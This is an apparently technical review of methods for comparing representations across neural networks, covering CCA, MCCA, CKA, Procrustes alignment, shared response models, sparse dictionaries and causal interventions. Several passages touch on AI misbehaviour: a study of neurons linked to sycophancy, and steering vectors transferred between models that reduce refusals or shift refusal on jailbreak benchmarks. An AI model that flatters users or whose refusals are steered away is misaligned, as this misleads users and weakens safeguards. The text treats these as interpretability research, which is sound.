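CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance, so these high scores do not mean that the models share 200 directions. Suppose the first component of each model has a variance of 100 and the other 199 each have a variance of 1. If two models share only the first component, their CKA is 100²/(100² + 199), or 0.98. Radwan did not whiten the language models' activations, and when he tested individual ranks, he found that the common structure in these models is a single dominant direction.

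That direction could reflect something as simple as sentence length. Many language models have extremely large activations at the first token, and averaging over tokens dilutes them more in long sentences than in short ones. Shuffling the sentences can't rule this out, since each sentence has roughly the same length in every model. Removing the part of the activations that sentence length predicts would test this.

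Individual neurons agree much less. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Pythia model with 11 other language models and with a second copy trained from a different seed. For each neuron in one model, the study used part of a set of 627 sentences to find the most correlated neuron in the other, then measured their correlation on the remaining sentences. It averaged the results over layers at four relative depths.

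The average correlation was 0.27, which corresponds to only about 7 per cent of the variance. Randomly rotating one model's activations lowered it slightly, to 0.25, and the drop occurred in all 12 pairs, including those with different architectures. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original neurons. The neurons' own directions therefore match across models slightly better than random directions, but they are far from the directions that match best. Scores based on canonical correlations cannot detect this small advantage because rotation does not change them.

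### Neurons linked to repetition and sycophancy

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* applies pairwise CCA to 23 language models, but only to neurons associated with two unwanted behaviours, repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and sycophancy (conforming to a user's stated belief). For each model, a classifier selects the neurons that best distinguish text with the behaviour from other text, 20 to 61 for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy. These neurons can come from any layer, so there is no layer tuple to choose.

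The detailed comparison of models concerns sycophancy. It reduces each model's selected neurons to the principal components that explain 90 per cent of their variance, and runs CCA on matched responses. It does this once with the neurons' activations and once with their contributions to the layer's output. The average results over pairs of models are:

| Score | Activations | Contributions to output |
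|---|---|---|
| First canonical correlation | 0.938 | 0.974 |
| Mean canonical correlation, all pairs | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| Mean, same family | 0.627 | 0.677 |
| Mean, different families | 0.480 | 0.639 |
| Mean, base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.754 | 0.798 |
| Mean, random neurons | 0.222 | 0.233 |

The dataset has 6,678 responses, mostly in pairs that answer the same question. Even if each pair counts as one input and CCA keeps 38 components, the most for any model, there are about 88 inputs per dimension. The chance ceiling is then about 0.21, so the number of responses is not the main problem if the matched sample includes most of them.

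For the first canonical correlation, the main text gives random-neuron baselines of 0.367 for activations and 0.317 for contributions, but the appendix gives 0.667 and 0.817. The appendix suggests that CCA can find such high correlations by chance in a finite sample. But even with 101 dimensions, chance would produce correlations of at most about 0.34 if the inputs were independent and had no extreme outliers. The appendix values more likely reflect real agreement between random neurons, since all the models process the same text. Shuffling the responses would distinguish the two explanations.

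The baseline for the mean also depends on how many components the analysis keeps. If random neurons are less correlated with one another than the selected ones, explaining 90 per cent of their variance takes more components, and the extra components are weakly shared and lower the mean. This may account for part of the gap between selected and random neurons.

Selecting neurons with a classifier also makes the models likely to agree. In every model, the classifier chooses neurons that respond to the same label, so the shared direction may be little more than the distinction between sycophantic and truthful answers. Repeating CCA after subtracting each class's average activation would show whether the models agree on anything else about the responses.

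Ten of the 23 models are instruction-tuned versions of others in the group, so the models are not independent examples. Pairs made up of a model and its tuned version have the highest mean correlations. Comparisons between model families are therefore better evidence of broad sharing than the average over all pairs.

### When agreement between pairs extends to the group

High pairwise scores can sometimes prove that a whole group shares a direction. For M networks of equal width, let m be the mean squared canonical correlation over all pairs. The MCCA eigenvalues then have the sum Md, and their squares have the sum Md(1 + (M − 1)m). Since the largest eigenvalue is at least the second sum divided by the first,

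largest λ ≥ 1 + (M − 1)m.

Every network must carry some part of a component when λ exceeds M − 1. This bound guarantees that λ is that large if m is above (M − 2)/(M − 1), which is 0.5 for three networks, 0.75 for five and 0.95 for 23. The earlier three networks, with signals p, q and r, have m = 0.5, exactly at the threshold, and have no common direction. The mean correlations in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* are far below the threshold, so this argument does not apply to them.

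A similar argument, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, works for CKA. If two networks have a CKA of c, the second predicts the first's principal components with an average R² of at least c², weighted by each component's squared variance. If we treat Radwan's language-model scores as plain CKA, Llama-3-8B has a CKA of 0.978, 0.972, 0.968, 0.894 and 0.892 with the other five models. The squares of these scores add up to 4.43, so at least one principal component of Llama-3-8B must have a total R² of at least 4.43 across the five models. No single R² can exceed 1, so each model predicts at least 43 per cent of that component's variance.

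All six language models share at least one direction, although it could be the one related to sentence length. For the twelve similar vision encoders, the mean score of 0.865 implies a total R² of at least 9.2 out of 12, including the encoder that supplies the component, so at least ten of them must contain part of that component.

The sycophancy study's classifiers also give each model one fixed direction, and the values along these directions have a mean absolute correlation of 0.950 between models. If the signs agree, the corresponding eigenvalue for the whole group is at least 1 + 22 × 0.950, or 21.9 out of 23. This is strong evidence for one common direction, but the classifiers found it by fitting the same labels. The main text describes the scores as held out, while the appendix describes them only as associations on matched samples. If the classifiers were trained on these responses,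 part of the agreement could come from fitting the same examples.

Chen and Bonner's scores are evidence that networks share more than one direction. Each score is a median, so in a set of 20 networks, a dimension that scores 0.9 has a correlation of at least 0.9 with the predictions from ten or more of the other 19. Its total R² over all 20 networks, including 1 for its own, is then at least 1 + 10 × 0.81 = 9.1. Several such dimensions from the same network span a shared subspace, but up to nine of the other networks could lack any given dimension.

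| What the result supports | Results |
|---|---|
| At least one direction common to the whole group | Radwan's six language models; the sycophancy classifiers in 23 models |
| Directions common to most of a group | Chen and Bonner's most universal dimensions; Radwan's twelve similar vision encoders |
| Agreement between pairs only | Morcos and colleagues' image classifiers; the mean canonical correlations in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*; the neuron matches of de Varda and colleagues |
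| Cannot tell | Radwan's 16 joint components; GCCA on the layers of one language model |

None of these results establishes a subspace of several dimensions common to every network in a group. Radwan's vision data could be used to test for one more directly. The 13,394 photographs are too few for a reliable MCCA of all 2,048 ResNet-50 features, since that leaves only 6.5 images per dimension, but keeping 200 principal components per encoder would raise this to 67. Whitening those components and reporting each encoder's held-out R² would then show how many directions all the encoders share, at least among their larger components.

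## Do the shared directions affect what networks compute?

A high MCCA eigenvalue is evidence that several networks represent the same variable, but not that any of them uses it. For example, several image networks may each have a direction that tracks brightness. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W, and the direction's activation pattern a satisfies Wa = 0, then changes along a have no effect on that layer. The direction still has a high eigenvalue, because brightness varies across the inputs and every network receives it. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and measure the effect on the output.

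### Four interventions

In the table, h and h′ are a layer's activations on two different inputs, μ is the mean activation, P is the projection onto the subspace, v is a direction and α is a strength.

| Intervention | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | h − P(h − μ) | Does the network need the subspace? |
| Isolation | μ + P(h − μ) | Is the subspace enough on its own? |
| Swap | h + P(h′ − h) | Does its content determine the output? |
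| Steering | h + αv | Does a push along one direction change behaviour? |

The removal formula keeps the mean, as the experiments in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* do. Setting activations to zero can harm a network simply because zero is outside their normal range. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing neurons' activations with their activations on another input.

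The network may use the subspace even if removing it has little effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites evidence that later components can compensate for a missing one.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses swaps to search for directions. It trains a rotation so that swapping part of the rotated activation changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Swaps can also give misleading results. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations and the next layer subtracts one from the other. They cancel out on every real input, but copying only one neuron's activation from an input where it differs changes the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a case like this, though it says exact cancellation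 is unlikely in practice.

### Readout weights and patterns as interventions

MCCA gives each network readout weights and activation patterns, and intervening on the weights differs from intervening on the patterns. In the earlier two-neuron layer, the activations are s + c and c, where s is shared and c is private. The readout weights for s are (1, −1), but its activation pattern is (1, 0).

| What the intervention removes | Activations afterwards |
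|---|---|
| Projection onto the weights | s/2 + c and s/2 + c |
| Projection onto the pattern | 0 and c |
| The pattern times the readout | c and c |

Projecting out the weights sets the readout to zero but leaves half of s in both neurons, including one that didn't carry it before. Projecting out the pattern removes s, but also the first neuron's copy of c. Only the third version removes s and nothing else. For a whole subspace with weights W and covariance matrix Σ, it is

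h − AWᵀ(h − μ), where A = ΣW(WᵀΣW)⁻¹.

What remains is uncorrelated with every shared variate, so no linear readout can recover them.

Steering has the same problem. Adding the weight vector scaled by α, α(1, −1), raises s by 2α but also lowers c by α, while adding the scaled pattern, α(1, 0), changes only s. Patterns are therefore better for steering, and weights are better for measuring.

Steering directions and probes (readout directions) also transfer between networks differently. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits one linear map from model A to model B and another from B to A. It transfers a steering direction from A to B with the forward map, and a probe with the transpose of the reverse map. The two methods give the same result if the map is a pure rotation. In MCCA, a push δ in network 1 changes the shared variates by W₁ᵀδ, and the matching push in network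 2 is A₂W₁ᵀδ.

### Matched controls

Any large enough change to a layer will damage the output, so each intervention needs a comparison, usually the same intervention on a random subspace of the same dimension. In a layer with d dimensions, a random r-dimensional subspace holds only r/d of the variance on average, whereas a shared subspace may hold most of it. Removing a random subspace also weakens every signal by about the same small proportion, which later layers can easily tolerate.

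*DecodeShare* (2026), which studies a subspace that one model uses across several tasks, therefore uses controls that match the shared subspace in both dimension and the amount of activity removed. One way to do this is to draw random subspaces from only the leading principal components. Suppose a layer has 100 components with variance 10 and 900 with variance 1, and the shared subspace has 50 dimensions and a total variance of 300. A random 50-dimensional subspace has an average total variance of 95 if it is drawn from the whole layer, and 300 if it is drawn from the 180 largest components.

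Steering vectors transferred between networks need a different control, because a fitted map might produce an effective vector by chance. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares its transferred vectors with random directions and with vectors mapped by a rotation fitted to mismatched pairs of concepts.

An effect limited to one behaviour is also more convincing evidence than general damage. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) removed a subspace that tracks the number of characters in a line of text, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

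### A conceptual subspace in Llama-3.1 70B

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* removes, isolates and swaps the 1,180-dimensional subspace it found across the layers of this one model. The task is a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads up to 48 example descriptions with their words, then must name the concept in a new description. With 24 examples, the model gives the right word 88 per cent of the time.

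The swap experiments corrupted the prompt and then restored only the subspace's content from the intact prompt. A score of 100 per cent means the restoration brought the correct word's log-probability back to its original level. The score peaked at 91 per cent for corrupted example descriptions, 88 per cent for corrupted example words and 98 per cent for a corrupted query, all around layers 40 to 42. Random subspaces of the same dimension scored far lower.

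Removing the shared subspace lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers (44–45 and 77–78), which left the word with less than 37 per cent of its original probability. Removing random subspaces had little effect, even when they had 2,048 dimensions. Keeping only the shared subspace preserved nearly normal performance in most layers, but not in the last ones. The model did not fail completely when the shared subspace was removed, which the paper attributes to redundancy or compensation. Attention may contribute, since it still lets later layers retrieve information from earlier tokens.

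Another test used a rotation fitted on other concepts to move the difference between two concepts from one prompt to a second prompt with different examples. At layer 44, this shifted the log-odds between the two concepts' words by 17.1 on average, close to the effect of using the second prompt's own subspace.

These results are good evidence that the model uses information in the subspace, but weaker evidence that the subspace matters because it is shared across layers. The random subspaces match it only in dimension. With at most 1,854 concepts as inputs, the centred activations span no more than 1,853 of the 8,192 dimensions. The shared subspace lies within this span and covers at least 64 per cent of its dimensions, so it probably contains much more of the variation between concepts than a random subspace does. Random subspaces drawn from the same span, or the 1,180 leading principal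 components, would be a fairer comparison.

The interventions also project onto the readout weights, so removal may leave part of the shared signals in place.

The paper analysed five other models separately:

| Model | Layers | Dimensions | Shared subspace | Share of all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 38–79 | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50–63 | 5,120 | 1,221 | 24% |
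| Llama-3 8B | 16–31 | 4,096 | 1,245 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16–31 | 4,096 | 1,250 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22–28 | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32–36 | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |

The advantage over random subspaces was smaller in these models, and in Qwen2.5 3B random subspaces often did as well or better. The paper concludes that small models rely less on a distinct conceptual subspace. A simpler explanation, based on the last column, may be that a random subspace with 75 per cent of a model's dimensions captures most of any signal, so the shared subspace has little room to do better.

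### Steering vectors moved by an affine map

Steering experiments do compare separate models. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used ten million tokens to fit an affine map, Ah + p, from activations h at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B to those at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They computed steering vectors in the small model by subtracting its mean activations on one set of prompts from those on another. They then mapped these vectors to the large model and compared them with vectors computed directly in the large model.

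On 13 multiple-choice tasks, the mean correlation between the large model's scores under the two kinds of vector ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These figures probably overstate how well the transfer worked. The correlation is across questions, and both sets of scores come from the same model, so questions where the model is already much more likely to give one answer can produce a high correlation even if neither vector has much effect. At strength zero, the two sets of scores are identical and the correlation is exactly 1. The reported results don't include a random direction for comparison.

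In a second, more direct test, a vector that reduces refusals was transferred to the large model and worked about as well as one computed there, although each point on the curve is based on only 15 responses.

Bello and colleagues also add the offset p to the transferred vector. The offset should cancel, because a steering vector is the difference between two activations that both contain it. Adding it shifts every transferred vector in the same direction.

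The two models belong to one family and share a tokenizer. Even within this family, transfer doesn't always work well. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred vectors that change the language of the response, without the offset, and found that they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors transferred by rotation scored 5.6 points lower on faithfulness than the target model's own.

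### Behavioural directions across five model families

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) tested transfer between model families. Kim and Han gave 300 anchor prompts to one model each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. They described any direction in a model by its cosine similarity to each of that model's 300 centred anchor activations, which gives 300 coordinates with the same meaning in every model.

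For each of ten behavioural contrasts, such as harmful against benign requests, a direction was computed in each model from 100 pairs of prompts. The directions for the same contrast had a mean cosine of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and these four. The layers were chosen to maximise this similarity, so 0.79 is somewhat optimistic. Classifiers were also trained on the coordinates of all the models but one and tested on the one left out. They identified the right contrast for 83 per cent of prompts when that model was one of the four and for 16 per cent when it was Gemma, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

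To steer Mistral, they averaged the other four models' directions and converted the result into Mistral's space using only the anchor prompts. The table shows the change in each score between steering strengths −5 and +5.

| Score | Transferred direction | Mistral's own | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
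| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The transferred direction is clearly better than a random one, though for sentiment and emotion it has less than half the effect of Mistral's own. The refusal score is the fraction of outputs that a safety classifier judges safe, so harmless nonsense also counts as refusal. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 64 per cent to 15 per cent or less at both extremes with every direction, including the random one, which shows why the random control matters.

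This method doesn't whiten the activations, so directions with large variance dominate the transfer. MCCA gives low-variance directions equal weight, and with only 300 prompts it would find perfect agreement between any of these models.

### Selecting image features by agreement

In *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*, Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) used CCA between pairs of vision transformers to choose features for image classification. They trained a linear classifier on the canonical variates and compared it with classifiers trained on the original features and on principal components. Over six pairs with reduced dimensions, CCA raised ImageNet accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point over the original features and 2.0 points over principal components, while removing 57 per cent of the dimensions.

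Much of this gain may come from whitening rather than from agreement between the networks. When CCA keeps all of a network's dimensions, it only whitens and rotates that network's features. This is an invertible linear map, so it adds no information from the other network, but it can make a classifier easier to train. The smallest transformer improved from 34.2 per cent to 44.7, 44.8 and 44.8 per cent with three different partners, as one would expect if the partner made no difference. CCA also kept every dimension in the case with the study's largest gain, from 29.0 to 41.6 per cent.

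The largest network's results show what selection adds:

| Dimensions kept | CCA | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (all) | 81.2% | 79.6% (original features) |
| 768 | 80.9% | 79.8% |
| 384 | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| 192 | 76.3% | 78.1% |

Accuracy falls as CCA discards more directions, so the discarded ones also contain useful information. Comparing CCA with whitened principal components would separate the effect of agreement between networks from that of whitening.

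On the Caltech-101 image collection, CCA reduced one network's accuracy from 86 to 55 per cent, while principal components raised it to 92. Lewis and colleagues attribute this to the collection's uneven class sizes. Whatever the cause, a new classifier can show only that the features contain information about the classes, not that the network's own later layers use it.

### A direct test for separate networks

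None of these studies tests a subspace that MCCA found across separate networks. The Llama study compares only layers, and the steering studies choose directions for their effect on behaviour. The success of steering suggests that some shared directions affect what networks compute, but it doesn't show whether the many others that MCCA might find do too.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, offers a useful starting point. His method learns one matrix per network so that activity moved from one network to another produces the right behaviour. To test MCCA, researchers would instead fix the directions by correlation and only then measure their effects:

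1. Fit MCCA on one set of documents, with the layers fixed in advance, and keep the components that have a high held-out correlation in every network.
2. On new documents, remove the shared subspace from each network in turn, using both weights and patterns as in the formula above. Compare the increase in prediction error with that from removing other subspaces of equal dimension and variance.
3. Isolate the shared subspace and its controls in the same way.
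4. Give network 2 one input and network 1 another. Replace network 2's shared variates with those of network 1:

h₂ + A₂(W₁ᵀ(h₁′ − μ₁) − W₂ᵀ(h₂ − μ₂)),

where h₁′ is network 1's activation on its own input and the variates have variance 1. Measure how far network 2's output moves towards the output it would give for network 1's input.

5. Repeat the swap with variates from network 2 itself, which shows the largest effect to expect, and with directions fitted to shuffled inputs, which shows the effect of chance.
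6. Repeat step 4 for every ordered pair of networks, since one network may use a signal that another ignores.

If the swap between networks works nearly as well as the swap within network 2, the shared variates have the same role in both networks. If only the swap within network 2 works, that network uses the subspace, but the other network's values can't replace its own. If neither swap works and removing the subspace does no more damage than the control removals, the networks may share only information about the input that none of them uses, although later layers could also compensate for the removal and hide a real role.

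## Would other alignment methods find the same shared structure?

The main objection to CCA and MCCA is that whitening makes a low-variance direction count as much as a high-variance one, so networks with very different geometry can look identical. Procrustes alignment, centred kernel alignment and shared sparse dictionaries all take scale into account and can give different results for the same networks.

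### Does scale matter?

Kornblith and colleagues argue against full invariance partly because of how networks train. Even in a linear model, gradient descent first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most, so a model that stops training early may barely use the directions in which they vary least. Scale also determines the distances between inputs, which depend mainly on the largest principal components. The success of style transfer shows that these distances carry useful information.

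The reply is that the next layer's weights can make up for any difference in scale. For example, a weight of 100 makes a signal with a standard deviation of 0.01 as large as one with a standard deviation of 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites a 2019 counterargument that batch normalisation, which rescales neurons' activations during training, applies an invertible linear map yet changes how a network behaves.

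Defenders and critics of CCA are asking different questions. Defenders want to know what a linear layer could read from the activations if its weights were free to adapt, and scale doesn't affect that when there is no noise. Critics want to know how a network arranges its inputs and which signals a layer would pick up after limited training, and scale affects both. For example, many training methods penalise squared weights, so the penalty on a weight of 100 is 10,000 times the penalty on a weight of 1.

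### Generalised Procrustes analysis

Generalised Procrustes analysis (GPA), which J. C. Gower introduced in 1975, matches several activation matrices by rotation and reflection only. It looks for a consensus matrix U and one orthogonal matrix Ω_m per network that

minimise Σₘ ‖X_mΩ_m − U‖², subject to Ω_mᵀΩ_m = I.

Orthogonal matrices preserve all distances and angles between inputs. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, reject general linear maps because these can absorb scale and reshape the covariance. They centre the activations, add columns of zeros to narrower networks, and scale every matrix to the same total size. The algorithm then alternates two steps:

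1. For each network, compute the singular value decomposition X_mᵀU = PSQᵀ and set Ω_m = PQᵀ, the rotation that brings X_m closest to U.
2. Replace U with the average of the rotated matrices.

Neither step can increase the total squared distance, but the procedure converges only to a local minimum (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026, *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*). MCCA avoids this problem because its eigenproblem gives the best solution directly.

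Generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA) discards nothing, so a low-variance shared direction remains in the rotated activations. But it has little influence on the fit, and a small rotation error can obscure it. Suppose a network has a shared signal with variance 1 and a private one with variance 90. A rotation error of 6 degrees between their directions adds private activity with a variance of about 1 to the shared signal's coordinate. The correlation between that coordinate and the signal is only about 0.71.

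Running GPA on whitened activations would give a method close to MCCA. Every rotated column would have variance 1, so minimising the distances would maximise the sum of the pairwise correlations, which is the SUMCOR objective applied to a full set of components. Most of the difference between Procrustes alignment and canonical correlation therefore comes from the whitening.

### The shared response model

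Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, applied a related method from brain imaging to trained networks. The shared response model (SRM) describes every network's activations with the same k columns, S:

minimise Σₘ ‖X_m − SW_mᵀ‖², subject to W_mᵀW_m = I.

If k equals the layer width, each W_m is a full rotation and the SRM is the same as GPA. With a smaller k, the SRM also reduces the number of dimensions. *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* (2022) makes the same distinction between the SRM and hyperalignment, a Procrustes method for brain recordings that keeps all the dimensions.

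Reducing the dimensions can remove a weak shared direction, because the SRM keeps the directions that explain the most variance. If each of M networks has its own private signal of variance p, one column of S can hold the average of these signals and explain a total variance of p. A column for a common signal of variance v explains Mv. In the earlier example of three networks with variances 90, 9 and 1, where only the third signal is common, the totals are 90, 9 and 3. With k = 1 or 2, the "shared response" consists entirely of private signals. With ten networks, the common signal would explain 10 and rank second.

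Lu and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks and ten ResNet-18 networks on each of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They fitted the SRM on images the networks had not seen, then tested it on others. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the SRM explained 91 per cent of the variance for CIFAR-10 and 89 per cent for CIFAR-100. It explained less in the small networks' early layers and in the ResNet-18 networks.

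Ten unrelated networks would score about 10 per cent if S is the average of their rotated activations, since each network makes up a tenth of it. The last-layer results are therefore good evidence for the strong form of universality, but only among networks with the same architecture and labels. Lu and colleagues attribute the match to the shared inputs and task, because the last hidden layer must arrange the images so that the output layer can separate the classes.

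### Agreement on individual inputs

The consensus matrix U is also called a barycentre, because it is the average of the networks' activations under the Procrustes distance. The barycentric alignment of Saha and colleagues is the same method as GPA, so it treats faint directions the same way. Its main use is to score each input by the average cosine similarity between the networks' aligned activations for that input.

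One study aligned 21 image classifiers and tested the result on 5,000 new images. For each image's activation in one network, the closest activation in another network came from the same image 64 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the network, compared with 0.02 per cent by chance. The average correlation between corresponding coordinates was only 0.35 to 0.53. Matching images can succeed with moderate correlations because it combines many coordinates, so high accuracy does not mean that the networks share most of their activity.

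Images with high agreement were usually typical, unambiguous examples of their category. Agreement tended to be high for the same images across different groups of trained networks, but scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained networks.

Hosseini and colleagues instead measured how far the aligned activations of four vision models lay from their consensus on 1,024 captioned images. On the images where the vision models agreed most, their agreement with language models was up to twice as high as on other images. When one vision model was left out of the fit, its distance from the other three models' consensus correlated only moderately with the disagreement among those three (0.21 to 0.43). MCCA could score each input in a similar way by the spread of the networks' variates, but low-variance components would then count as much as high-variance ones.

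### A comparison across ten languages

Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, compare GPA and GCCA directly. They gave translated sentences from TED talks to ten language models, one for each language. After aligning the models, they took a sentence in one language and checked whether the closest sentence in another was its translation. The average accuracy over pairs of languages was:

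| Method | 3 languages | 5 languages | 10 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate rotation for each pair | 0.571 | 0.471 | 0.430 |
| GPA | 0.572 | 0.474 | 0.433 |
| GCCA | 0.628 | 0.531 | 0.487 |
| GPA with a learned correction | 0.637 | 0.553 | 0.503 |

The correction in the last row is their own proposal, a small neural network that moves each rotated activation towards the models' average direction.

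GCCA beats GPA by 5 to 6 percentage points at every size. Joint fitting is unlikely to be the reason, because GPA is also fitted jointly and is at most 0.3 points better than separate rotations. Whitening is a more likely explanation. Testing GPA on whitened activations, or CCA on each pair of languages, would help separate the two effects.

Joint fitting helped when two networks matched poorly. Achara and colleagues trained two image classifiers mostly on edge drawings, then fitted a linear classifier on one network's activations and applied it to the other's. Its accuracy rose steadily as they added normally trained networks to the GPA fit. They argue that GCCA is unsuitable for such transfers because it distorts distances, but they didn't test GCCA on this task.

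Although GCCA has the advantage in retrieval, it left matched images, written captions and spoken captions slightly farther apart on average than GPA did (0.744 versus 0.729).

Neither method improved clustering. The test grouped short user requests by intent and scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for perfect ones. The score was 0.198 without alignment, 0.198 with GPA and 0.194 with GCCA. Unlike GCCA, GPA could not be expected to change the score, because the clustering depends only on distances within one model and a rotation preserves them.

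GCCA was also more sensitive to mismatched inputs. When Achara and colleagues shuffled 75 per cent of the training sentences in each of three languages, GCCA's retrieval accuracy fell more than GPA's. The detection threshold for two networks may explain why. If only a quarter of the rows still match, a true correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.2, and CCA needs about 26 inputs per dimension to detect it instead of three. GPA also loses weak signals, but they had little influence on its fit to begin with.

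The GCCA formula in their main text differs from standard MCCA. It minimises the sum of ‖X_iΦ_i − X_jΦ_j‖² over all pairs, subject to Σₘ Φ_mᵀΦ_m = I, which fixes the size of the weights rather than the variance of the variates. Taken literally, the formula would favour directions along which the networks barely vary, since two nearly constant columns are always close together.

The algorithm in the appendix resolves the discrepancy. It replaces each X_m with its left singular vectors, which are the whitened activations up to a constant factor. The constraint then fixes the total variance of the variates over all the networks, as in MAXVAR. The algorithm takes the smallest eigenvalues of MI − C, where C is the covariance matrix of the joined whitened activations. Each equals M − λ, where λ is an eigenvalue of C, so the smallest ones correspond to the leading MCCA components. If the experiments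 used this algorithm, the GCCA results are standard MCCA results.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, produces a score without finding any directions. Its linear version can be written in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼcᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² × Σⱼ bⱼ²).

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the variances of the two networks' components, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between component i of one network and component j of the other. For two networks of equal width d, the mean squared canonical correlation is Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ²/d. Both scores use the same correlations, but CKA gives more weight to high-variance components.

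The example with variances 90, 9 and 1 shows how much this matters. Procrustes similarity is the highest cosine similarity that two whole activation matrices can reach after rotation.

| Score for each pair of networks | Only the faint signal shared | Only the dominant signal shared |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Linear CKA | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

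CKA is even more sensitive to scale than Procrustes alignment because it squares the variances. A CKA close to zero is therefore no evidence that two networks lack shared directions.

Kornblith and colleagues report that CKA identified corresponding layers in networks trained from different random initialisations, while CCA did not do so reliably. This is a good reason to prefer CKA for matching layers, but it doesn't mean the directions CCA finds are spurious. Neighbouring layers may carry much the same information at different scales, and CCA would have trouble telling them apart because it ignores scale.

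The choice of method doesn't always affect the conclusion. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks on three tasks with both SVCCA and CKA, and both scores grouped the networks by architecture.

CKA can also measure the similarity of two inputs with another function, called a kernel. Gröger and colleagues point out that a narrow Gaussian kernel emphasises inputs that are close together, which makes CKA more like a measure of nearest-neighbour agreement.

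### Shared sparse dictionaries

MCCA can find a shared subspace without identifying the individual features in it, because it cannot separate signals that have the same eigenvalue. A sparse dictionary can separate them if they are rarely active together. It can also hold more features than a layer has dimensions, because only a few need to be active at once.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth et al., 2025) trained one dictionary on the final layers of three vision models. Each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into a list of feature strengths and keeps only the largest ones, and its own decoder, which reconstructs the model's activations from such a list. At every training step, one randomly chosen model encodes a batch of images, and all three decoders reconstruct their own model's activations from the resulting lists. This encourages each numbered feature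 to have the same meaning in every model.

Thasarathan and colleagues found features ranging from colours and textures to whole objects, and a strong correlation between how universal a feature is and how important it is. The training may contribute to this correlation, because features that help reconstruct all three models reduce the error most. For the same reason, a dictionary can easily miss a faint shared signal.

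*SharedSAE* compares its shared dictionary for four language models with a linear map between the models' raw activations. Both methods predicted one model's activations from another's, for all 12 ordered pairs. The dictionary explained more of the variance on every pair, averaging 72.6 per cent against 61.0 per cent for the linear map. The dictionary's encoders are nonlinear, so they may recover information that regression and MCCA miss.

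However, the comparison is probably biased towards the dictionary. Its cross-model predictions rescale the features at every token using the target model's response, which the linear map doesn't receive. In an earlier, smaller run, using a fixed scale instead lowered the explained variance from 60.2 to 54.5 per cent, a drop about half as large as the dictionary's lead. The paper's main cross-model results also use 128 features chosen by a vote across all four models, including the target. If this comparison did the same, the dictionary's predictions used even more information from the target.

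The R² of a linear regression depends on the target's variance, so the 61 per cent shows that the linear agreement between pairs of these models extends to their large components. The layers lie at about 85 per cent of each model's depth, so part of this agreement may come from the models' shared task of predicting the next token.

How much a dictionary's features are shared across models also depends on how researchers train it. In the smaller run, removing the reward for reconstructing other models lowered the median correlation of a feature across models from 0.87 to 0.70, and the variance explained across models from 60 to 4 per cent. When features were selected separately for each model, the median correlation was 0.79 for SharedSAE and zero for its reimplementation of universal sparse autoencoders on the same four models. The number of features is also not a measure of the number of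 shared dimensions, because one concept may occupy several features. SharedSAE, for example, has two features for the word "United".

### Choosing a method

| Research question | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which signals can a linear layer read from every network? | MCCA, with each network's held-out R² | Needs many inputs and ignores scale |
| Do the shared signals account for much of each network's activity? | MCCA, with each network's variance fraction | One large signal can dominate the fraction |
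| Do the networks place inputs at the same distances from one another? | Generalised Procrustes analysis | Faint shared signals have little influence |
| Which few columns best summarise all the networks' activity? | Shared response model | Large private signals can displace shared ones |
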